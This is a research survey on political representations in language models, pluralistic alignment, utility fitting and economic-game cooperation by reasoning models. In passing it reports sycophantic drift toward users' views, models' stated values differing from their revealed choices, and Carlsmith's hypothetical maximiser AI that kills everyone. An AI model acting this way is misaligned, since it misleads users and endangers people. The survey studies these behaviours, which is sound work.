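It remains unclear whether today's much larger models have a comparable direction for wellbeing. Later researchers have tended to study different questions. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) concludes that models predict people's wellbeing better in some places than in others, and other researchers use models' choices to infer how the models rank outcomes.

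### Whether models use what probes find

A probe may extract information that the model never uses. The wellbeing study cannot rule this out, because Freire and colleagues read the embeddings but did not change them. In the sentiment study, intervening on the direction it identified affected the models' performance on both artificial tasks and real data, which shows that the models use that direction.

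Kim and colleagues tested whether changing a model's activations changes the political slant of its writing. They had three models write 1,134 short essays on nine issues, such as immigration and gun control, while pushing the activations of the attention heads most predictive of political slant in a liberal or conservative direction. GPT-4o rated how liberal or conservative each essay was, after the researchers checked that its ratings closely matched those of ten people from across the political spectrum. When they steered at least 64 heads, the correlation between the push and the essay's slant was 0.61 for Llama 2, 0.40 for Mistral and 0.38 for Vicuna. The effect was strongest on immigration and abortion. Pushing harder than they did in these tests made the essays incoherent.

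So the direction influences what the models write, but not reliably enough to control every essay. It may also have less influence on other tasks. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang points out that it is unclear how such representations contribute to a model's decisions, and tests the same kind of direction on other political tasks, including detecting bias.

Tam steered Llama 3.1 8B left or right along a political direction on 150 unfinished sentences. When steered left, the model continued "Medicare for All would" with praise for universal insurance. When steered right, it called the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed those words to a real Republican congressman, apparently inventing the quotation. Steering also changed its recommendations of where to live, from Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle on the left to cities such as Omaha and Tulsa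 on the right. Its answers about which car to buy hardly changed.

The direction therefore includes cultural associations as well as policies, like the link between Taylor Swift and the Democrats that Lee and colleagues found. This is good evidence that the model uses what it has learned about the two parties, but weaker evidence that it understands why each party's ideas belong together, because neither party's principles give a reason to favor Omaha.

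Removing the direction had much less consistent effects than adding to it. The model completed "Bernie Sanders represents" with a neutral statement about Vermont, but its output still described Medicare for All as "a step back for patient care". The model can evidently lean to one side without the direction that the probe found. Tam suggests that it may represent partisanship in several directions, or that later layers may restore what the researcher removed.

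Asghari and Nenno intervened in their model without steering it. They gave it an unfinished sentence about how misbehaviour is met in the "strict father" frame, which it correctly completed with "punishment". They then replaced the frame's name with random noise and restored the original activations one place at a time. The right answer came back when they restored activations at the end of the frame's name in the early layers, or at the end of the sentence in later ones. The model was therefore using information at those places, although the task required little more than recalling what the frame means.

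Sometimes an intervention changes a model's activations without changing its answer in the expected way. Hu and colleagues asked a model about taxing the rich to help the poor while shifting its activations toward the political right. They then translated each layer's activations into the words those activations made most likely. "Negative" was the leading answer until the last two layers, where it was replaced by "subject", which could begin a sentence calling the question subjective.

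Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, found a similar difference between two models of about the same size. When strongly steered towards conservative positions, Google's Gemma 2 9B gave more conservative answers, while Llama 3.1 8B increasingly refused to answer. The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, ideally each with a recognisable meaning. The average political statement activated 7.3 times as many features in Gemma as in Llama. Kabir and colleagues concluded that Llama refused because it lacked the political concepts it needed.

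That conclusion is doubtful. Not every feature that responds to a political statement is political, and the autoencoder for Llama was built for the base model, not the chat version that Kabir and colleagues tested. Tam also steered the same Llama model into producing fluent right-wing arguments. Tam asked the model to finish a sentence, whereas Kabir and colleagues asked it to choose between two political answers, which its post-training may have taught it to avoid. If so, Llama's refusals are weak evidence of which political concepts it has.

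## Maximising a single score when people's values differ

Llama's refusals suggest that post-training can change how a model answers political questions without changing what it knows about politics. Training a model to raise a score based on the preferences of people who disagree can have a different effect.

### Two ways to learn from the same disagreement

Suppose the nurse whose manager passed her over asks a chatbot what to do. Answer A is to make a formal complaint, and answer B is to talk to the manager first. Sixty per cent of the people surveyed prefer A, and 40 per cent prefer B.

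If each person writes down the answer they prefer, a model that gives A the probability q has an average prediction loss of

loss(q) = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The loss is lowest where 0.6/q = 0.4/(1 − q), which means q = 0.6. There it is 0.67. A model that gave A a probability of 0.98 would have a loss of 1.58. Prediction therefore pushes the model to copy the disagreement, as it did with the comments on the nurse's story.

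Training on a reward usually has two stages. Developers first fit scores to people's choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of someone preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)

Here r is an answer's score and σ is the function that converts a probe's total into a number between 0 and 1. To reproduce the 60 per cent, A's score must lead by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. At this stage, the lead still records the 60–40 split.

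In the second stage, training pushes the model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The developers choose the penalty's weight, β. In the ideal solution, each answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e<sup>r/β</sup>. If the starting model gives A and B equal probability, the trained model gives A with probability σ(0.41/β).

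| Penalty weight β | Probability of A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 |

At β = 1 the model happens to match the people asked, but with a weak penalty it gives the majority's answer almost every time. A starting model that already predicts A with probability 0.6 would move to 0.69 even at β = 1, because training adds the majority's lead to a model that already reflects it. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) call this loss of minority views "preference collapse" in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*.

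Giving the majority's answer can still be sensible. If the chatbot must give one short answer and knows nothing about who is asking, always choosing A suits 60 per cent of users. Giving each answer as often as people prefer it suits only 52 per cent on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Always choosing A does harm when the user wants to know what people think, or when the 40 per cent have a reason she needs to hear.

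### Majorities that no score can reproduce

Suppose a third answer tells the nurse to look for a job on another ward, and three groups of equal size rank the answers as follows.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complain | Talk | Leave |
| 2 | Talk | Leave | Complain |
| 3 | Leave | Complain | Talk |

Two-thirds of people prefer complaining to talking, two-thirds prefer talking to leaving, and two-thirds prefer leaving to complaining. No single score can reproduce all three majorities, because it would have to rate complaining above talking, talking above leaving, and leaving above complaining. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century.

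The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores in this example are equal for all three options, so they predict an even split on every pair, although the real splits are two to one. Each person's ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only when the rankings are combined into one.

Using several scores avoids the problem. Halpern and colleagues propose a weighted set of reward functions in which, for every pair of answers, the share of rewards that favour one answer matches the share of people who do. Three rewards, one for each group, would reproduce the cycle exactly. They prove that a fairly small set can come close to this match for any population, but finding a perfect set can be computationally very hard, even for a single question. A good match also doesn't identify the real groups, since infinitely many mixtures of people could produce the same percentages. In their experiments, sets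 of rewards matched the way people's preferences were divided better than the best possible single reward.

Someone must still decide how to use the set of answers. A chatbot could show the nurse all of them, choose the one that suits her stated values, or pick one at random according to the weights.

### Conflicts that one person can have alone

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin is best known for arguing that values such as liberty and equality, or justice and mercy, can conflict even for one person, as loyalty and skill did for the hospital manager. Even a perfect method for combining different people's preferences would not resolve such conflicts. Conversely, people who care only about patients' health could still split 60–40, or even produce a cycle, because they disagree about which nurse would serve patients best.

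Developers often handle several values by scoring each one and adding the scores using fixed weights. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) criticise this method for two reasons. One is that some reasonable compromises can never get the highest total, whatever the weights. Suppose the manager can fill the post in three ways, each scored from 0 to 1 for fair procedure and for the skill of the nurse it selects.

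| Way of filling the post | Fair procedure | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Promote whoever has served longest | 1 | 0 |
| Hand-pick the best nurse | 0 | 1 |
| Hold quick interviews | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If fair procedure has weight w and skill has weight 1 − w, the other two options total w and 1 − w, and the interviews total 0.4. One of the first two totals is always at least 0.5, so the interviews never come first, whatever the weights, although many managers would choose them. Ranking each option by its lower score would put the interviews first. The problem here is adding weighted scores, which is only one way to reach a single number.

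Their other criticism is that a weighted sum lets a large enough gain on one value make up for a serious violation of another. Bao and colleagues imagine a hospital compliance officer who wants a rapid briefing for the board about a suspected data leak. A faster or more useful briefing should not make up for exposing patients' records. They recommend treating privacy as a limit that every answer must respect, or ranking the objectives so that a lower one counts only when the higher ones are satisfied. This protects the patients, but a fixed ranking also decides in advance a conflict that Berlin might have wanted people to judge case by case.

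### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model could reflect people's different values. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates them with the question of whether a city should have more car-free streets. In its invented figures, half the residents want a broad expansion, 30 per cent want an expansion with exemptions, and 20 per cent want to keep things as they are.

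| Kind | What the model does | Answer about car-free streets |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents every reasonable view | Sets out all three positions |
| Steerable | Answers faithfully from a view that someone specifies | Gives priority to people with limited mobility, if asked to |
| Distributional | Gives answers as often as a chosen population does | Gives the three positions 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time |

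The name "Overton" comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public regards as acceptable. Somebody has to decide which views fall within it, and a careless choice can make a fringe claim look as well supported as its rivals. Steering a model towards a group can produce a stereotype of that group. A distributional model repeats harmful opinions as often as people in its target population hold them, and that population is hard to choose for a chatbot with users everywhere.

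A model can also match a population's overall answers while being badly wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two groups of equal size, in which 80 per cent of one and 20 per cent of the other choose option A. A model that swapped the two groups' percentages would still get the overall 50–50 split exactly right.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, object that all three definitions ignore what happens within a conversation. Suppose one nurse tells a chatbot that only a coward would not complain, and another tells it that complaints poison relations on a ward. If it agrees with both, its answers taken together cover both views, but each nurse hears only what she already thought. In a small test on disputed questions of value, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o tended to move towards the user's opinion without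 giving good reasons for changing position. The researchers concede that their measure depends on somebody's judgement of what counts as a good reason.

### The range of answers before and after post-training

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues presented early evidence in 2024 that standard post-training makes models less pluralistic in the distributional sense. Base models reflected the values of different countries better than their post-trained versions did. Those models are now old, but a later study found a similar effect in newer ones.

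*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks with more than one valid answer. In one task, a model saw some of a person's answers to a values survey and had to predict the next. Post-training significantly reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and increased it in seven. On tasks with free-text answers, the post-trained models gave the real texts a lower probability than the base models did in 117 of 144 comparisons and a higher one in two. On eight tests of general ability, post-training usually helped or made no difference, so the models had not simply become worse at learning from examples.

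The survey results show what kind of damage this was. They include a third version that the researchers trained themselves. Loss is the same measure as in the nurse example, so lower is better.

| Model | Base | Post-trained | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, loss | 1.50 | 4.10 | 1.36 |
| Gemma 3 12B, accuracy (%) | 42.1 | 40.4 | 42.6 |
| Qwen3 14B, loss | 1.74 | 4.35 | 1.48 |
| Qwen3 14B, accuracy (%) | 41.1 | 40.6 | 44.3 |
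| Llama 3.1 8B, loss | 1.57 | 1.76 | 1.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy (%) | 41.6 | 39.4 | 41.7 |

Post-training hardly changed how often Gemma's first choice was right, but it nearly tripled the loss. The base model gave the person's real answer a typical (geometric mean) probability of about 22 per cent, while the post-trained model gave it less than 2 per cent. The post-trained model still roughly identified the most likely answer, but assigned it far too much probability. The nurse example would lead us to expect this when the penalty is weak.

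However, the comparison does not show that maximising a reward caused the change. During post-training, models also learn to imitate example answers, and Sorensen, Newman and colleagues suggest that training on many tasks with one right answer may have contributed. The much smaller effect on Llama shows that the size of the loss depends on the developer's methods.

### Methods that restore the range

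Spectrum Tuning starts again from the base model. The researchers assembled over 90 tasks from more than 40 data sources, including opinion surveys, poems in a given format and random draws from a bell curve. Each training example is a task description, usually followed by several answers from the same person or source in random order. The model learns to predict only the answers. It must predict the first answer from the description alone, so it does best by spreading its probability over all plausible answers. For later answers, it does best by adjusting to the person or source whose answers it has already seen.

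On multiple-choice tasks from sources outside the training data, the tuned models had a lower loss than the base models in 14 of 15 comparisons. Their accuracy was higher in three, lower in two and about the same in ten. The method therefore mainly improved how the models spread probability across the answers. It used no chat-style training, so the results do not show that a working assistant can keep this range.

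Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, used American survey data to further train Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model that had already been through post-training. The model's mean distance from the public's answers on new questions fell from 0.22 to 0.13, where 0 would be a perfect match. Adjusting the original model's confidence by the same factor on every question reduced the distance to 0.17, so overconfidence explains about half of the improvement. In a second experiment, Jo trained the model on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, in which 100 people might be asked to name something to read besides books. The model moved closer to people's answers but lost its ability to write creatively.

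Prompts can also recover some of the range of people's values. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) had a base model guess a group's answers to a set of questions, choosing guesses that best predicted one another. They then gave these guesses to a chat model as examples. The chat model predicted countries' survey answers with 71.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.2 per cent when the examples came from the real survey, and did worse with no examples. This suggests that base models contain usable information about different groups' values. But the method did not significantly help for Nigeria or Russia, and it made predictions for Brazil worse. The study also counted only a country's most common answer as correct, so a model could score full marks and still leave out every minority view within the country.

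### Whether models have a single scale of values

The single score discussed so far comes from the developers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues claimed in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that large models have developed coherent utilities of their own, meaning that their choices fit a single scale of how good each outcome is.

They used a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a ceramic mug or physicists discovering a new particle. They showed pairs of these to 23 models, which had to reply with only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair 20 times, half of them with the options reversed. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread s, and adjusted these numbers until the following formula matched the choices as closely as possible:

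P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(s<sub>x</sub>² + s<sub>y</sub>²))

Φ gives the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a number. For example, if x averages 1, y averages 0 and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time.

The fitted utilities predicted 92.0 per cent of GPT-4o's choices on pairs left out of the fitting, compared with 50.3 per cent for a program that answered at random. The utilities generally fitted larger models' choices better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, so these models' choices were more consistent than the three groups' majority preferences. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the models have values "in a meaningful sense".

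The basic measurement has been replicated, though its meaning is disputed. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated it with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average.

A model whose choices fit a utility function well may still have more than one value, so the result is compatible with value pluralism. If a person ranks a list of outcomes without contradicting herself, some utility function fits her choices, even if she reached the ranking by weighing loyalty, skill and mercy separately. Requiring a model to answer "A" or "B" also prevents it from saying that the two outcomes cannot be compared, as some pluralists would say of certain pairs.

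The way researchers question models may also affect the results. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier studies in which the apparent consistency of models' values depended strongly on the method of questioning, and in which models' stated values differed from those their choices revealed. Mazeika and colleagues likewise found models that denied ranking one group's lives above another's but made choices that implied such a ranking.

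Consistent choices also do not show that a model pursues what it ranks highly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a gap between models' utilities and their behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues did find that larger models more often named the option with the highest fitted utility when answering open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. But the small Llama 3.1 8B scored only 36.6 per cent on their measure of this.

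Models' choices can also be consistent when the amounts they give are not. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a described person would pay for various things. For the amounts to be consistent, a person who would pay £10 for a mug and £15 for a lamp should want £5 to swap the lamp for the mug. Ford and colleagues conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the models' answers. They studied models' judgements about people, so their results are only indirect evidence about any preferences the models themselves may have.

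Mazeika and colleagues tried to replace a model's utilities with those of a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group of people who discuss a public question. After further training, Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the assembly's majority 90.6 per cent of the time, up from 73.2. However, a language model simulated the citizens from census profiles, and a score based on majority votes treats a 51–49 decision like a unanimous one. If majorities preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of utilities could agree with all of them.

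### Maximisers and neighbours

Training a model by maximising a score may not make the model itself try to maximise anything. One way to study this is to test whether reasoning models cooperate less in economic games. It is still useful to ask what would be wrong with an agent that did maximise one thing.

In the essay *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith begins with Clippy, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to turn the universe into paperclips and which kills everyone to use their atoms. A powerful enough agent with a nicer goal, such as maximising pleasure and nothing else, would also have a reason to replace human beings with whatever produced pleasure most efficiently. Both agents treat other people's bodies, homes and plans as material for their own goals.

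Carlsmith contrasts agents that maximise a single score with agents who are "nice", meaning that they respect boundaries and give some weight to what others want simply because the others want it. He imagines a sect of law-abiding people who spend their spare money on paperclips and keep boxes of them in their garages. A neighbour may think this a waste, perhaps rightly, since the money could have paid for music lessons. But in a liberal society the garages are theirs, and she leaves the paperclips alone even if she could take them without being caught.

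This tolerance does not extend to people who torture a child, even in their own living room. Carlsmith also rejects the view that every preference deserves satisfaction, partly because some people are sadists. He admits that the details are difficult. For example, respect for boundaries does not settle how much a government may tax rich paperclip collectors to help poor people who would rather have staples.

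In Carlsmith's hardest case, the collectors become richer than everyone else by entirely fair means, and most of the future's resources go into paperclips. He thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but a different kind of wrong from killing people and taking their things, and one that gives others much less justification for using force. An agent that compared futures only by how many paperclips and how much joy they contained would miss this difference.

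### Objectives that include fairness

Defenders of optimisation can reply that these complaints are all about badly chosen objectives. An objective can include fairness, rights or diversity, and training will then favour them. Suppose somebody writes the nurse a third answer, C, which explains when to complain and when to talk first. If 80 per cent of people prefer C to A, and 86 per cent prefer it to B, its score is about 1.39 higher than A's and 1.79 higher than B's. Training with β = 0.1 would then make the model give C almost every time. Although the reward is a single number, the model learns to present both views because the raters preferred that answer.

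Ordinary post-training may lead models to offer several viewpoints. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports the suggestion that current methods are compatible with Overton pluralism because long answers usually include several perspectives. Developers can also train for this directly, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes doing so with reinforcement learning on one small model.

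The reply shows that maximising a score need not always erase disagreement, but it is a weaker answer to Carlsmith, who grants that a goal could consist precisely in everyone's boundaries being respected but says that such goals are rare in practice. The way the goal is written also matters. An agent that maximised the number of promises kept in the world would break its own promise whenever that led two other people to keep theirs, and most people would not call it trustworthy. A defender can fix this example by rewriting the objective to count only the agent's own broken promises. But the objective then works as an ordinary rule against breaking promises, which the developers had to understand before they could write it. Whether they can specify enough of what people value in this way is a separate dispute.

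The reply also leaves open who chooses the objective. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that a system can perform almost perfectly and openly while serving one group at the expense of others. He therefore treats alignment mainly as a question of governance, including whether the people a system affects can challenge its goals. Suppose the hospital provides the nurse's chatbot and has trained it to reduce formal complaints. The chatbot might still present both options fairly but put talking to the manager first. The nurse would have no way of knowing why, and nobody to ask to change the score the chatbot was trained on.

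## Experiments with economic games before and after reasoning training

In an economic game, players make choices that earn points or money for themselves and others. Many of these games are social dilemmas, in which each player gains by not cooperating, but all do better if everyone cooperates than if no one does. Researchers have long used these games to study people and now give similar instructions to language models. The results bear on whether training a model to reason toward high scores makes it worse at cooperating.

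### The public goods game

Four players each hold 100 points and decide separately whether to put them into a shared project. The organiser doubles the contributions and divides the total equally among all four, including anyone who contributed nothing.

| Number who contribute | Each contributor ends with | Each player who holds back ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 200 | – |
| 3 | 150 | 250 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 |
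| 1 | 50 | 150 |
| 0 | – | 100 |

A contribution of 100 points becomes 200, of which the contributor gets back only 50. A player therefore earns 50 points more by holding back, whatever the others do. But if all four hold back, each ends with 100 points instead of 200.

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, gave this game to pairs of models from four developers. In each pair, one model answered directly and the other reasoned first. The researchers also used two simpler games. In their prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to give the other 100 points, and any points given are doubled. In the dictator game, one player decides how much of 100 points to give a partner who starts with none and has no say in the decision. Each model played each game 100 times.

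| Model | Public goods: contributed (%) | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated (%) | Dictator game: average share given (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96 | 95 | 49.6 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 20 | 16 | 42.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 96 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 2 | 3 | 29.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 3 | 48.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0 | 0 | 27.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99 | 100 | 41.0 |
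| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 93 | 96 | 32.1 |

The reasoning version cooperated less in every pair, but the size of the difference varied widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributed in 93 of 100 trials even with extended thinking on, so a model can reason at length and still cooperate. DeepSeek-V3, which had no reasoning training, contributed in only 23. It gave away almost half its points in the dictator game, though, so it wasn't selfish in general.

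Two models from one developer can differ in many ways besides reasoning. Li and Shirado therefore had GPT-4o write out a fixed number of reasoning steps before choosing whether to cooperate. Its cooperation rate fell from 96 per cent to 33 per cent with fifteen steps, and most of the fall came within the first five or six. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and choose again had a similar effect. This is better evidence than a comparison between models that the reasoning itself matters, though GPT-4o also wrote the headings for its steps. In one trial, the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", a goal the instructions never mentioned.

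The researchers then had groups of four play ten rounds without telling them how many there would be. Groups of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of o1 earned 740. These figures appear to be gains over keeping every point, since a group gains 400 points a round, or 4,000 over ten rounds, when all four members contribute. If so, the GPT-4o groups achieved about 98 per cent of the possible gain and the o1 groups about 19 per cent. In groups with two of each, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less. GPT-4o responded by reducing its contributions. Although o1 contributed more over time, cooperation settled below 50 per cent.

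### Comparing the models with people

Li and Shirado took their title from a 2012 study by David Rand and colleagues, which found that people who decided quickly in a public goods game were more likely to cooperate than people who took longer. Other researchers dispute Rand's conclusion that people cooperate by intuition and become selfish when they reflect. Even if that conclusion is right, the comparison with models is loose, because a model that answers at once isn't acting on an impulse it might later restrain.

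GPT-4o's near-universal cooperation is also unlike human behaviour. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) cites reviews of earlier experiments in which people cooperated about 37 per cent of the time in one-off prisoner's dilemmas and contributed an average of 37.7 per cent of their points in public goods games. The games differ in their details, but reasoning training took OpenAI's model from far above these human averages (95 and 96 per cent for GPT-4o) to somewhat below them (16 and 20 per cent for o1).

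### Misunderstanding the game or reading it correctly

Li and Shirado conclude that reasoning does not contribute to social intelligence, by which they mean the ability to make decisions that work out well in exchanges with others. But o1's choices could still reflect a correct understanding of the game. In a single round with strangers, a player who contributes loses 50 points and gets nothing in return. The prompts set no goal and described future interaction as "uncertain". A person could understand the dilemma and still keep the points because they wanted more of them.

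One way to test this reply is to change the payoffs so that cooperation is also the selfish choice. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this with the "harmony game", in which each player earns more by cooperating, whatever the other does. Three older models without reasoning training, including GPT-4o, did not reliably cooperate. Three reasoning models, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, cooperated almost every time. Because the older models sometimes failed to cooperate even when it would have earned them more, their cooperation in other games is weaker evidence of social understanding than it looks. The newer models also differ in size, data and post-training, so reasoning training may not be the only reason they did better.

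The defence is less convincing when the same group plays ten rounds. The o1 players could see that hardly anyone was contributing and that they were earning little, but they kept cooperating only about 20 per cent of the time. No single player can rescue a group, but one can contribute for a round or two and continue if others follow. The o1 players also did not decide strictly by calculating payoffs. They cooperated somewhat more when players had more points to contribute, although multiplying all the points by ten leaves the argument for holding back unchanged.

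### Paying to reward and punish

People often keep cooperation going by punishing those who don't contribute, even when the punishment costs them something. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether models would do the same in a game that behavioural economists had already run with people. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, each of which went as follows:

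1. Each player chose to join a group that allowed rewards and punishments or one that did not.
2. Each player received 20 tokens and contributed any number of them. The organiser multiplied a group's contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally among its members.
3. Members of the group with sanctions received 20 more tokens. They could keep these or spend them on one another. One token spent on a reward gave another player one token, and one token spent on a punishment took three away.

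In general, a player who starts with e tokens and contributes c earns

(e − c) + αT/N

from the shared project, where T is the group's total contribution, N is its size and α is the multiplier. Each contributed token returns only α/N to the contributor, which is 1.6/7, or about 0.23, if all seven join one group. If everyone contributed everything in the group with sanctions and spent nothing on them, each player would have 52 tokens per round. If nobody contributed, each would have 40.

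| Player | Average contribution (of 20) | Punishments per reward | Average tokens per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 1.66 | not reported |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 0.22 | 43.7 |
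| o1-preview | 9.2 | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 0.60 | 39.8 |

The paper's subtitle says that reasoning models "become free-riders", which describes o1-mini well. It contributed five tokens or fewer 69 per cent of the time, usually joined the group without sanctions, and eventually stopped contributing. In one explanation, it wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff because nobody could enforce cooperation. But its groups earned less than GPT-4o's, so the policy did badly even by its own stated standard. A single o1-mini player among six generous ones might have done much better, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did not test mixed groups.

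OpenAI's o3-mini contributed more as it reasoned more, which is the opposite of what the subtitle suggests. At low and medium reasoning effort, it mostly contributed about ten tokens every round regardless of what happened, and at medium effort it never contributed five or fewer. Its earnings fell as its reasoning increased, probably because it also punished more. At high effort, it earned less than players would have earned by contributing nothing. The researchers ran the high-effort version and o1-preview only once each because of the cost.

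Every model gave more rewards than punishments, while people did the reverse. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest that models may not understand deterrence. Another possible explanation is that post-training discourages models from harming other players, whether or not they understand deterrence. In Rai and colleagues' study of social norms, models expected much more confrontation than people did, so expecting others to confront an offender evidently doesn't make a model confront one itself. People's behaviour also depends on the setting. Someone who says nothing when a stranger pushes into a queue may be willing to fine an anonymous player who keeps 20 tokens.

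Li and Shirado tested whether models would give up points to punish a player who had taken points from another. GPT-4o did so in 98 of 100 trials and o1 in only 59. DeepSeek's reasoning model did so in all 100 trials, and its ordinary model in 95. Reasoning training does not seem to have a consistent effect on how often models enforce norms.

### Differences between developers

In 2026, Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, most of them lasting ten rounds. The models behaved much alike when they had to outbid an opponent, guess what others would guess or coordinate on the same option. They differed greatly in ten cooperation games, including prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 per cent of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5 per cent.

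These two averages are not quite comparable. The nine frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, faced only scripted opponents and played each one once per game. The other models also played against one another, and a model that reciprocates will cooperate less if its partners defect more. The table therefore includes how often each model cooperated just after its partner had cooperated and just after its partner had defected.

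| Model | Overall (%) | After partner cooperated (%) | After partner defected (%) | First round (%) | Last round (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 100 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 86.9 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 89.7 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3 | 12.5 | 6.1 | 12.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 0.5 |

The difference between the extremes is clearly real, because GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated, even in the first round or with a partner who had just cooperated. The first three models sensibly cooperated with cooperators and stopped when a partner defected.

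The last round distinguishes these three. The prompts gave the number of rounds, so a selfish player has no reason to cooperate in the tenth. If both players expect defection in the tenth round, they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth either, and so on back to the first. People don't usually follow this argument all the way, and 10 to 20 per cent typically still cooperate in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in about half of ninth rounds and in no tenth rounds, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57 per cent of tenth rounds. Affonso suggests that Claude values cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may simply not reason backward from the last round.

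Affonso concludes that a model's developer predicts cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability does. This holds best for Anthropic, whose four largest models cooperated between 69 and 71.5 per cent of the time. OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5 to 53.7 per cent and Google's from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent. Among OpenAI's models, cooperation fell from 50 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 6 per cent in GPT-5 Mini but was 48 per cent in the later and larger GPT-5.4, so knowing that OpenAI developed a model is little help in predicting whether it will cooperate.

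Affonso compared versions of the same model and found that reasoning made little difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 per cent of the time without extended thinking and 39.3 per cent with it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 28.5 and 26.5 per cent. DeepSeek's R1 cooperated slightly more than V3, although R1 had never cooperated in Li and Shirado's two dilemmas. These comparisons are strong evidence against a general rule that reasoning makes models selfish.

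These results also raise doubts about whether a model has a stable level of cooperation. Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed in every one of Li and Shirado's public goods trials, but cooperated only 8 per cent of the time in Affonso's games and in about half of the rounds in de Melo and colleagues' experiment. Llama 3.3 70B contributed more than people did in the game with sanctions, but cooperated only 20 per cent of the time in Affonso's games. Other players' reactions cannot explain the difference for Gemini, because it rarely cooperated even in Affonso's first rounds. The wording may explain some of it, since Li and Shirado offered a choice between contributing "to a group project" and keeping the points "for yourself", while Affonso labelled the options with neutral letters. People choosing a model to negotiate for them would learn little from its score in one such study.

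### Seeing more of the past

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a longer memory of past rounds often makes language models cooperate less, even though it lets a player reward loyalty and punish cheating. Copies of seven open models played four games for up to 500 rounds. In the prompts, the researchers told the models to aim for long-term rewards and said that another round would follow with 99 per cent probability. They varied how many past rounds the models could see, from none to 80.

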